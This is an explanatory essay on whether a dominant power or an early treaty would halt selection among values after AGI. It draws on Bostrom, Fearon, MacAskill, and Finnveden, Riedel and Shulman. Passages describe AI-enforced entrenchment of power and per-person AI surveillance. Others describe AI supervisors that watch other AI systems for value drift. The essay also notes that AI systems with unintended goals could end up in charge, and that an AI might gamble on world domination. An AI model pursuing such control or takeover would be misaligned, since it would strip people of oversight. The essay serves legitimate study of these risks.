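# Would a dominant power or an early agreement stop selection among values after the AI transition?

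## What selection on values is and what would stop it

Selection on values happens when some values become more common because their holders grow, copy themselves or conquer faster than holders of other values. It can happen without anyone changing their mind. For example, if members of one religion raise six children each, members of another raise two, and the children keep their parents' faith, the first religion will grow faster than the second.

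Writers on the long-term future care about selection on values mainly because of the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do nearly all the work people do now, including military and scientific work. The transition would follow the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. A group with AGI could grow by building more machines and running more copies of its AI workers, without needing to raise children or win converts. A difference in growth between two groups could therefore appear quickly and compound for a long time.

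Differences in growth might stop compounding if one power came to dominate the rest, or if several powers struck an enforceable bargain early. The values people held at that moment, and the political habits they had inherited, would then matter far more than competitive success. If neither happened, the fastest growers might come to make up most of the future world, whatever anyone wanted.

### The conditions for selection

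Selection on values requires three conditions to hold at once, the same three that natural selection requires. Groups must differ in their values. Each group's successors (children, recruits, copies or later governments) must mostly keep its values. And the differences in values must make some groups grow faster than others in population, wealth, territory, computing power or anything else that gives a group more say over what happens.

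Selection stops if any one of these fails. If everyone has the same values, it makes no difference who grows. If children pick their values at random, a group's growth does not spread its values. The last condition is that the values themselves must contribute to growth, for example by leading a group to save more, have more children or fight harder. A group that grows fast because it happens to sit on an oilfield will also spread its values, but luck of that kind does not favour one kind of value over another in the long run.

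### How farming spread

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi uses the rise of farming as the main historical example. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though the early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the foragers.

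Farming could spread despite making life worse largely because farmers had more children. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports that Bocquet-Appel compared remains from 200 cemeteries and estimated that lifetime births per woman in the Levant rose from about 4.5 to about 10 after farming began. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes his theory that populations first grew by 1% to 2% a year, until new infections, poor diet and infant deaths raised the death rate to match the birth rate.

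The spread of farming in Europe looks like selection in the strict sense, with little persuasion. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the advance of farming, which moved at roughly a kilometre a year, and fitted the simulation to the ancestry of 618 Neolithic individuals. In the best fit, about one in a thousand farmers at the advancing edge converted a forager each year, which added only about half a per cent to the speed of the advance. Farmers and foragers also rarely had children together (under 3% of matings), so the farming way of life passed down almost entirely within farming families, closely meeting the inheritance condition for selection.

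The example has weak spots. LaPolice and colleagues note that their learning rate does not distinguish foragers who took up farming willingly from those whose neighbours forced them to. In southwest Asia, where farming began, its spread changed people's ancestry little, and researchers have concluded that ideas moved more than people did. LaPolice and colleagues are wary of this inference because migrating farmers could leave the same pattern in their simulations. The harm to health was also uneven. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, note that stunted growth often appears among the earliest farmers but varies by region. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* cites a growing body of work that finds much smaller differences between foragers and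 farmers in body size, diet and infection than previously thought. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker in many places, but not everywhere.

Farming is also a practice rather than a value, but it seems to have changed people's values. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI. They suggest that farming led larger groups of people to live close together, that this favoured hierarchical government, and that people's values probably shifted from egalitarian ones towards more acceptance of hierarchy.

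The spread of farming matters for the future because nobody decided it. Individual families may have chosen to plant crops, but no one chose a farming world over a foraging one, and Stone Age people had no means of doing so. Assadi thinks most of them would probably have chosen foraging, which is a reasonable guess. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen, whether the result is good or bad. A compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied still counts as a chosen future rather than an evolutionary one. So does a world with plenty of competition, such as markets and elections, provided that somebody set up the competition for a purpose.

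### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose group A grows at a continuous rate a, and group B at a continuous rate b. After t years A is e^(at) times its starting size and B is e^(bt) times its own, where e is about 2.718. Divide one by the other, and the ratio of their sizes has been through a multiplication by

e^((a−b)t)

How fast the balance shifts depends only on the gap between the two growth rates, so growth of 30% against 20% shifts it as fast as growth of 11% against 1%.

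If A and B start at equal sizes and A grows at 30% a year while B grows at 20%, A will be e^1, or 2.7, times as large as B after 10 years and hold 73% of the total. After 30 years, A will be e^3, or about 20, times as large and hold 95%. The table compares this with a gap of one percentage point. All the numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Years elapsed | A's share, 10-point gap | A's share, 1-point gap |
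|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 52% |
| 20 | 88% | 55% |
| 30 | 95% | 57% |

A one-point gap in growth rates has about the same effect over a century as a ten-point gap has over a decade. At the low end of the estimates above, early farming populations grew about one point faster than neighbouring populations that were not growing, and a century is short on an archaeological timescale.

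Group B still gets richer in this example. At 20% a year for 30 years, it grows to about 400 times its original size, though it ends up with a say over only 5% of the world's resources. That should satisfy anyone in B who cares only about having enough, but not anyone who cares what most of the world's resources go towards. People sometimes disagree about whether selection is alarming because they differ on which of these they want.

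If the gap in growth rates closes at year 10, for whatever reason, both groups may keep growing, but at the same rate, so their shares stay at 73 and 27 percent for good. The shares would have stayed at 50 and 50 if the gap had closed at the start, and the slower group would have had almost nothing left to protect if it had closed at year 30. The final shares therefore depend heavily on when differential growth stops, a moment this report calls consolidation.

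The gap also has to favour the same side for a long time. If A leads for ten years and B leads by as much for the next ten, they finish level. Assadi suggests that selection among institutions looks weak in modern history partly because technology has changed so fast that practices that work well at one stage lose their advantage before they can take over. If technological change slowed or stopped, selection would have enough time to work.

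### Three ways to stop it

The formula applies only when there are two groups, they grow at different rates, and the larger can crowd out the smaller. If any of these conditions is removed, selection between the groups ends, though what remains differs in each case. Assadi's paper gives a matching list of what could prevent an evolutionary future: world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong advantage for defenders.

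**One actor could remove its rivals.** If A conquers B or gains the power to veto whatever B does, A's values shape the future regardless of growth rates. The lead this would take is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of superiority, technological or other, that is enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that this level depends on the situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Domination can also require much more than the ability to destroy, since a state that can ruin every other state has no such advantage if the others can ruin it in return.

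A power that holds the advantage does not stop selection unless it acts on it. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in the first year of its atomic monopoly and declined to use it. Another doubted that it ever had one, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Nobody can settle which of them is right.

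**Equalising growth.** If A and B agree on rules that keep a and b equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays constant. They might cap expansion, tax the faster grower or divide new resources in fixed proportions. The result is a mixture in which each side's share depends on what it could demand when it signed. Small communities do this without an outside power to make them, though great powers would find it much harder. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited the number of licences in the 1970s, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, watching one another for cheating.

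**One way to stop selection is to make displacement impossible.** Under defence dominance, technology makes territory much easier to hold than to take. B can then ignore A's growth, because A cannot use its size to conquer B, and each group's values are secure inside its own borders. But while unclaimed land or space remains, A can keep growing into it, so B's share of the whole keeps shrinking even though B loses nothing it already had. The shares settle only when there is nothing left to claim. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that if star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, and the rule for allocating them, whether first come first served or an auction, would shape everything after it.

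Bostrom's term *singleton* covers the first of these outcomes and much of the second. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI. It could even be a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers give one another preferential treatment, which can make it worthwhile for outsiders to adopt the code too, as long as it produces coordinated action at the level of the whole world. A singleton need not be oppressive or uniform. It could contain many independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and it could work so unobtrusively that its inhabitants barely notice it. A government over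 the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and selection is one of them. Bostrom describes the remedy as reshaping the "fitness function", the rule that decides which traits lead to growth. For instance, a singleton could tax unlimited self-copying until it no longer gave an advantage. But the singleton would have to choose to do this, and Assadi says a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but would not guarantee it. If a singleton let its member groups compete freely, selection would continue among them. Bostrom also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does, whereas if one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it or take in its emigrants.

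### What lock-in means

A change that settles the long-run future is often called a lock-in. Under the definition most people in this debate use, from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a feature of the world is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A society can keep changing after a lock-in. *Global value lock-in* applies this definition to values. Before it, powerful actors might end up holding any of many different values. After it, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that set. Forethought uses the term even for a lock-in that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

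The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by whether anyone could still change things, but what "could" means depends on whom one has in mind. A ruler may be able to reform a regime and never want to, and an AI system built to dislike a certain change may have every practical means of making it. MacAskill regards cases like the ruler's as central. They count as lock-in if it is defined in terms of uncertainty rather than impossibility, because an outside observer could predict that the change will not come.

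Lock-in also leaves room for a great deal of change. One of MacAskill's examples is a society stuck in endless cycles of boom and bust, which is locked in even though it keeps changing. His other example is a world in which either the United States or China becomes the sole dominant power after the AI transition. The dominant country's government might later change beyond recognition, but which country became dominant could still make a lasting difference to what one should expect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise describe institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote or moral reflection.

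One drawback of the definition, which its inventors admit, is that it puts a dictator who makes a first impulse permanent in the same class as a thoughtful society that has reflected for centuries, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a drop in it counts.

Lock-in and consolidation can also occur without each other. A new world ruler with no firm plans, who might yet hand power back, has ended differential growth without settling much about the future, although MacAskill expects even that to narrow the range of futures. Competition can also produce a lock-in by itself. If technology stopped advancing and one set of practices won everywhere, the outcome would be highly predictable even though nobody had chosen it.

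### Four positions

People disagree about which of these things would happen. On the first view, one power would get far enough ahead during the AI transition to dominate the others, and its values, whatever they were, would then shape the future. Supporters of an early agreement expect several powers to survive and bind themselves by treaty, perhaps with AI systems as the enforcers, so that the terms of the deal would matter more than anyone's later growth. Others think that neither dominance nor agreement is likely or durable enough to rely on, and that competition would continue to determine the winners. Still others think that competition need not change values even if it never stops, because any group could copy the strategy of the fastest growers and use the gains for its own ends later, which would make a equal to b without anybody enforcing it.

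## The view that a single dominant power would end selection

Bostrom (2004) makes an early argument for this view in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines uploads, human minds copied from brains into computers, competing for work. Some buy arithmetic from one supplier, language from another and decisions about their own lives from a third. These uploads are more efficient than those who like doing things for themselves, and over time they crowd out the less efficient ones. The result could be a rich and sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers stay conscious but their lives become endless drudgery, and humour, friendship and play disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

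Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either outcome, though he predicts neither. He also argues that they could arrive quickly, since a population of uploads might double within days.

### Why one country could not opt out

A country that dislikes this trend could tax the outsourcers and subsidise the uploads who still enjoy their lives. The policy would work inside its borders, but the country would grow more slowly than a neighbour without the tax. If the tax reduces growth by two percentage points a year, a country that starts the same size as its neighbour will have only about 12% of their combined economy after a century. Selection would continue among countries even though it had stopped among the country's citizens. Eventually the country would become insignificant or drop the tax, and it may drop the tax early if it foresees its decline. Bostrom concludes that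 only a singleton could control evolution, because a world order without rivals can grow slowly without being overtaken.

Bostrom considers two less drastic remedies and rejects both. The first is to stop ruthless competitors from arising. Advanced technology could probably eliminate copying errors, but people also change as they learn, mature and combine new abilities, and preventing that might require a society in which nobody experiments. In any case, some people alive today would happily make endless copies of themselves. The second is to leave it to the market, on the theory that anyone who values the old way of life can pay for it. Bostrom doubts this would be enough. The stronger party might take the weaker party's property, the payers' values might change, and if a million people want the old way of life to survive, each can leave the others to pay for it.

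Bostrom thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if defence dominance let a slow-growing country keep what it had, because the fast growers would take everything that nobody yet owned.

### How a dominant power could stay dominant

Bostrom mentions surveillance and mind control as ways for a singleton to stay in power but does not go into detail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss the question in more detail in their Forethought paper. They ask who could overthrow an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can build as many loyal AI systems as it likes, and wants to keep its power.

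Rulers today depend on soldiers, police, clerks and power-station engineers, any of whom can strike, desert or change sides. If loyal AI systems can do all of this work at least as well as people, the ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The population can then threaten the ruler only by taking active steps, such as building a weapon, and a ruler whose AI systems far outnumber everyone else can watch for that.

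Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution of similar strength, and leaving without permission for unclaimed parts of space, where a colony could grow into a rival. The restriction on leaving would become unnecessary once the institution had claimed all the space anyone could reach. People could otherwise live much as they pleased, and could even vote on how the system should change.

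The paper also estimates the cost of a much more intrusive arrangement, in which one AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. That comes to about $88,000 a year per person, or several times the world's economic output for eight billion people. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A thousandfold fall would bring the cost below $90 per person per year, and would take about 12 years at the fastest rate and nearly 40 at the slowest. AGI would probably speed up the fall and also make the institution much richer.

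The cost therefore looks manageable, but a loyal AI system may not understand what a much more capable disloyal one is doing, so the institution might have to stay at the frontier of AI, perhaps by banning any AI more capable than its own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might cripple a centralised world but would damage only part of a decentralised one.

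### How its values could stay the same

Even if a dominant power lasted forever, its values could change. Written laws are a poor safeguard against this, because the people who write them cannot foresee every case. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind to consult, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed hard cases with the founders at length. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

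Keeping the stored mind intact is the easy part. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies, about 0.001% with five, and less than one in two billion with eleven. If the copies are stored on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

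But even a perfectly stored AI system can change its values without malfunctioning. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning may shift its values if they are tangled up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several protections that work together. Suppose a dispute arises a thousand years after the founding about whether some new kind of mind should have a vote. The institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI, none of which has had a chance to drift. It tells each copy the facts in a different order, lets the copies argue, and follows their verdict. The AI systems that do the everyday work aim to do whatever such a panel would recommend. Other systems, which have learned less, supervise them, and the institution frequently resets them to an earlier, thoroughly tested state.

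When many systems can judge a decision separately, a majority vote cancels random drift just as it cancels random damage to data. If each of eleven voters has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, a majority of them will almost never have drifted. But drift need not be random. A persuasive new argument might change the minds of all eleven, and the vote would then give no protection. The paper proposes having less-informed copies examine the reasoning of better-informed ones and flag any that violates something they never wanted to give up.

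If the copies still cannot agree, the institution can choose a safe but mediocre option and avoid the argument from then on. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or technological progress as well. That would probably work, but the most secure values would then belong to a society that had stopped examining them. Drift is also hard to define. An AI system that changes its view after learning something important might have lost its original values or might be applying them better, depending on what the founders wanted.

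All of this requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution faces an easier version of this problem than today's AI companies do, because it would need only roughly human-level AI and, without competitors, could use slow and expensive methods. If nobody solves even this easier version, they expect that AI systems with unintended goals would end up in charge and ordinary politics would not resume.

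### Why earlier regimes ended

Every past regime has either fallen or changed, which seems like strong evidence against the view that a dominant power would end selection. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles. He, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the causes of past change might stop operating.

Outsiders have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost World War II, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a regime without invading it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier. A power that ruled the whole world would have no outsiders who could conquer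 it or whose better lives could make its members lose faith.

The evidence on death and succession is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years. Both could be right if most dictators fall for reasons other than ageing, while the few regimes that survive those dangers change when the leader dies. Immortality would then greatly extend the rule of a dictator who was safe from coups and invasions, but do little for others.

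MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But the copies might fight one another, a problem that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise about brain emulations in general. People partly want things for themselves, so each copy would want its own happiness. A ruler would do better with AI systems that all cared about the same outcome.

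Internal rebellions come in two kinds. In one, the army or the security services lead the revolt or let it happen, and loyal AI systems in those roles would do neither. In the other, the people win even though the regime's supporters fight for it, which becomes very unlikely if the regime is strong enough. MacAskill adds that a ruler may not need to suppress or watch a population designed to love its government. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or rulers might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too.

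Even without a dictator, values could last longer if a society designs its successors to agree with it. Max Planck thought that science advances because old scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, such a society could lose that progress by accident. People might also use future technology to make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill's example is a religious zealot who chooses to become incapable of doubting his faith.

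New technology is the last of these disruptions. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. New technology would stop causing such changes once people had invented everything important, a point known as technological maturity, and it might stop sooner. A new technology changes who wins when the contenders are roughly equal, as farmers and foragers sometimes were, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it implausible that one could lift a powerless group above a dominant power with unlimited loyal AI.

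Each of these answers depends on the others. A long-lived ruler could still lose to foreign rivals, and a world government could still fall if the people who staff it deserted.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A new ruler would not need all of these technologies on the first day, because of what MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose a world government can make itself very likely to survive for 10 years. It could use those years to develop the means of surviving another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. Twenty periods, each twice as long as the one before, would add up to about ten million years.

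How well this works depends on what "very likely" means. If the government has a 95% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving all 20 is only about 36%. If it learns from experience, and the risk starts at 5% and halves each period, its chance of surviving forever is about 90%. The risk therefore has to keep falling for the government to last indefinitely. MacAskill gives no such numbers, but resets, redundant copies and better testing could plausibly reduce the risk in this way.

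Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described a similar process earlier, and added that the rulers would not have to decide at the start what to make permanent. They could first make society stable in general, then think for a few centuries and gradually become more certain of their values. In that case, lock-in might not happen at any single moment.

MacAskill suggests that the process may have started already. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived, in a modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States emerged from the AI transition as the dominant power and built AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long run even though they had none of the technology described above.

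### Would a dominant power want to stop selection?

The arguments so far concern what a dominant power could do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely, and accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never revise. MacAskill also accepts that a ruler might reflect, share power or step down.

The United States never fully used its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. One option, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, was to build up the arsenal and then threaten to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947. It treats superintelligence as a more tempting lead than the bomb because it might allow a bloodless change of regime, removing the need to kill millions of people, which was a large part of the reason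 for restraint. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group, drawing on Bostrom, also points to attitudes to risk. A government would probably refuse even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, while an AI system that cared only about the average outcome might accept them.

A ruler has ordinary reasons to stay in power. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with power, and giving it up risks handing it to someone worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that AI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that leaders would need a far more stable society just to live out their natural lives in safety. They also point out that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. Even a chance of one in a thousand per year leaves less than a 1% probability of avoiding it for 5,000 years. But that argument applies to any stable state,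 not only to one ruled by a single dominant power.

A dominant power only has to want to stay in power to end selection among rival powers, but this does not end selection among the people it rules. Suppose a democratic world government protects itself perfectly and lets everyone vote. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, once averaged about nine children per woman, according to the studies that Bostrom cites. If each person had one vote, a group like that would slowly gain control of the government, provided its children kept its beliefs. A group of uploads that could copy itself in a day would gain control very quickly. To prevent this, the government would have to limit copying, ration votes or put some values beyond the reach of voters, and each of these is a choice about whose values count. A dictatorship would not have this problem, because a group with no say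 over the government would not gain any by growing. A dominant power would therefore stop selection more completely if its population had less influence over it.

### How long it could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman exclude some things that no institution could control. The main one is alien civilisations, which might be at least as powerful as ours when the two first meet, though the three researchers cite models in which that meeting is billions of years away. Usable energy will also run out eventually, and some unforeseen physical event might affect the whole universe.

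They are most confident about a span of millions of years on Earth, partly because a society could reach it by giving up growth and new technology. Natural disasters are a serious risk even over that span. Toby Ord puts the risk that one of them will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate stayed constant for a million years, the total risk would be about 63%. The paper argues that AI systems would survive most disasters that would kill people. An asteroid or a supervolcano can cause a global catastrophe by blocking sunlight, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

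A singleton that lasted billions of years would have to leave Earth, which seems to threaten its unity, since orders take years to reach even the nearest stars. Bostrom suggests that it could build into every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is possible. They are less sure about preventing drift in AI systems than about storing information or defending a dominant power.

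### Whether to hope for it or fear it

Bostrom favors a singleton because it could protect things that people value but competition does not reward. It could tax the most ruthless competitors, protect property, ban a few dangerous kinds of mind and otherwise leave people to experiment, stepping in later if an experiment went badly. It could also prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for space. In his note on singletons, he considers it more likely than not that one will eventually form, but accepts that an oppressive one could be permanent.

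MacAskill thinks people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that such a ruler would be more likely than an average person to produce an extremely bad outcome, such as torturing enemies for fun. Moral progress has often come from the pressure to justify one's views to people who disagree. Even a decent dictator would lose that pressure, because he could avoid hearing the other side. A single ruler would also have nobody to bargain with, so the world would lose the gains from trade between people with different moral views.

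MacAskill's worries apply much more strongly to a singleton that one person or a small group seizes than to one with many participants. Bostrom similarly argues that a single state or group that pulls ahead and then imposes its rule can take most of the benefits for itself, whereas a singleton that people set up before anyone pulls ahead could share them more evenly.

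## The view that an early agreement among powers would end selection

One reason to expect rivals to strike a bargain before any of them pulls ahead is that war is destructive. Rivals who can roughly foresee how a war would end could agree on something close to that result and avoid the destruction.

### Why rivals fail to settle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that under broad conditions there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B both want the same territory. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original value and B 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B does better than that under any split that gives A less than 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, so any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than war.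 The width of this bargaining range, 0.20, equals the fraction of the value that the war would destroy.

The argument assumes that the two sides can divide what they are competing for into small shares. Fearon points out that even when a prize looks indivisible, such as a throne, rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, or draw lots, as Mafia dons have done with construction contracts.

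He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on a settlement within the range. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent them. If A wrongly believes it would win with probability 0.9, it will hold out for 0.72. B still wants 0.32, so the two demands add up to more than the whole. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that its army was better than they thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

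The other obstacle is that a power may be unable to commit itself to keeping an agreement. Suppose B has an AI programme that will raise its chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.9 next year, and that A values each year's share at 90% of the previous year's. If A fights now, it can expect 48% of the stake every year from then on. If A waits, B can offer it everything for one year, but after that B needs to leave it only 8%, which is all that A could then expect from a war. Waiting is therefore worth, at best, the same to A as about 17% every year, so A attacks. Both would have preferred a permanent split that gave A 58%, but B could not convince A that it would keep to the split once it was stronger.

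In this example A attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects B to attack later. Fearon sees some of this motive in 1914, when German leaders feared growing Russian power and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans, though he doubts that this motive alone caused the war.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If A would win with probability 0.8 by attacking first, but only 0.5 if B attacked first, A would need at least 0.64 of the stake to accept peace and B at least 0.40. These shares add up to more than the whole stake, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that leaders often face advantages this large, but smaller ones still narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept.

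AI could also narrow the range by making war less destructive. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that killing a country's human population destroys its production, whereas an attacker who hacks a population of digital workers can leave the hardware intact and take over the output. If war destroyed only 2% of the stake, the range in the first example would shrink to between 0.588 and 0.608, and a small misjudgement by either side would be enough to put an offer outside it.

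### Why dividing things once is not enough

Even if A and B overcome all this and agree on a split, the matter may not end there. Land, factories and computing power, unlike a collection of paintings, also help their owner win the next dispute.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this case as a series of rounds. In each round, one side proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war at odds set by the previous division. Suppose A makes the proposals, its chance of winning always equals its current share, and it starts with 60%. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake and B considers only the current round, A can take a fifth of B's remaining share each round. B's share falls from 40% to 32%, then to about 26%, and is below 5% after ten rounds.

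A more far-sighted B would concede less, because it would know that each concession weakens it. If B values each round at 90% of the one before, it would give up about 2.4% of its remaining share per round. Its share would still halve about every 28 rounds, without a war.

The result depends on how strongly a larger share improves the odds. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.6 however much it held, A's share could never exceed 0.68, and the split would last. Fearon finds that when extra territory has little effect on the odds, bargaining leads to a stable division from almost any starting point. When extra territory has a large effect, the side that starts larger nearly or completely eliminates the other. War becomes possible if even the smallest feasible concession would change the odds sharply. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence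 of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

After AGI, extra resources might greatly improve a power's odds of winning a war, since it could use computing power to run AI workers and have them build weapons. Relative strength would also shift if one side grew faster, even if neither side made new demands. A lasting settlement would therefore have to cover relative growth as well as the initial division of resources.

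### What a settlement would have to cover

A regular payment from the faster-growing power to the slower one can cancel a gap in growth. If A and B start with equal wealth and grow at 30% and 20% a year, A can keep them equal by giving B about 4% of its wealth at the end of each year. A would probably resent this and would have less reason to grow.

An agreement that only limited weapons would not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow until one side has overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than an immediate and damaging attack. A power could keep to its promised number of missiles while its economy grew to 20 times its rival's, then break the treaty and rearm faster than the rival could respond.

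The powers would therefore also need rules on copying AI workers, since a country could double their number as fast as it could build or buy computers. Limits on copies would have little effect unless someone checked what privately owned computers were running, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to govern any hardware that could run digital minds.

Even within the Solar System, most resources lie off Earth, where existing borders and property rights do little to settle who owns them. A society with access to them could soon dwarf one without. Bostrom and Shulman want additions to the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of conflict over these resources.

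Lastly, the parties would have to control the creation of new actors, above all those with power-maximising values, who value growth and resource use for their own sake. Even a new group that starts with a thousandth of the world's resources will hold half of them after 69 years if it grows ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else. A treaty that fixed the shares of the original signatories but ignored newcomers would only delay selection.

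### AI systems as enforcers

Fearon's second obstacle exists because no authority above states makes them keep their promises. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems could do this. A *treaty bot* is an AI system built to uphold an agreement and given the power to enforce it. It could handle terms that need judgement and are hard to write into an ordinary contract, such as a ban on "threatening" deployments. For many such jobs, it would have to be at least as capable as a person.

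Rivals who distrust each other could build the bot together, so that both understand how it works. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less skilled side could build the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. This removes most of the danger of hidden flaws, but it works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot.

MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, describes a treaty without a separate enforcer. Two countries agree that all their military and police AI systems will uphold the treaty, and each checks the other's systems. If one country's president later orders an attack that the treaty forbids, the army will not carry it out. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Such a treaty need not last forever, and both sides might want one just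 to avoid the losses from war and economic conflict. It is hard to say whether rivals could check each other's systems.

If such enforcement worked, B in the preventive-war example above could bind its future army to keep giving A 58%, and A would have no reason to attack. Enforcement would do less to solve the problem of private information. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. An honest and trusted AI adviser might talk leaders out of overrating their own armies, and a neutral one might settle disputed facts, but the parties could still bluff about what they would accept.

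### Separating deliberation from competition

Freezing relative growth would mean restraining economic development as well as armies, because almost any development could give someone an edge later. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), thinks a full pause on competition would be hard to achieve. As a stopgap, he proposes to *decouple* deliberation from competition. Deliberation, in his sense, is the process in which people work out what they want, learn from one another and resolve disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

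At present, a person who spends years competing for power is changed by it. Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each have an AI system that reliably acts for them. The systems earn money, keep their owners safe and fight if they have to, while Alice and Bob take as long as they like to decide what they care about. Each then tells their system how to use what it has gained.

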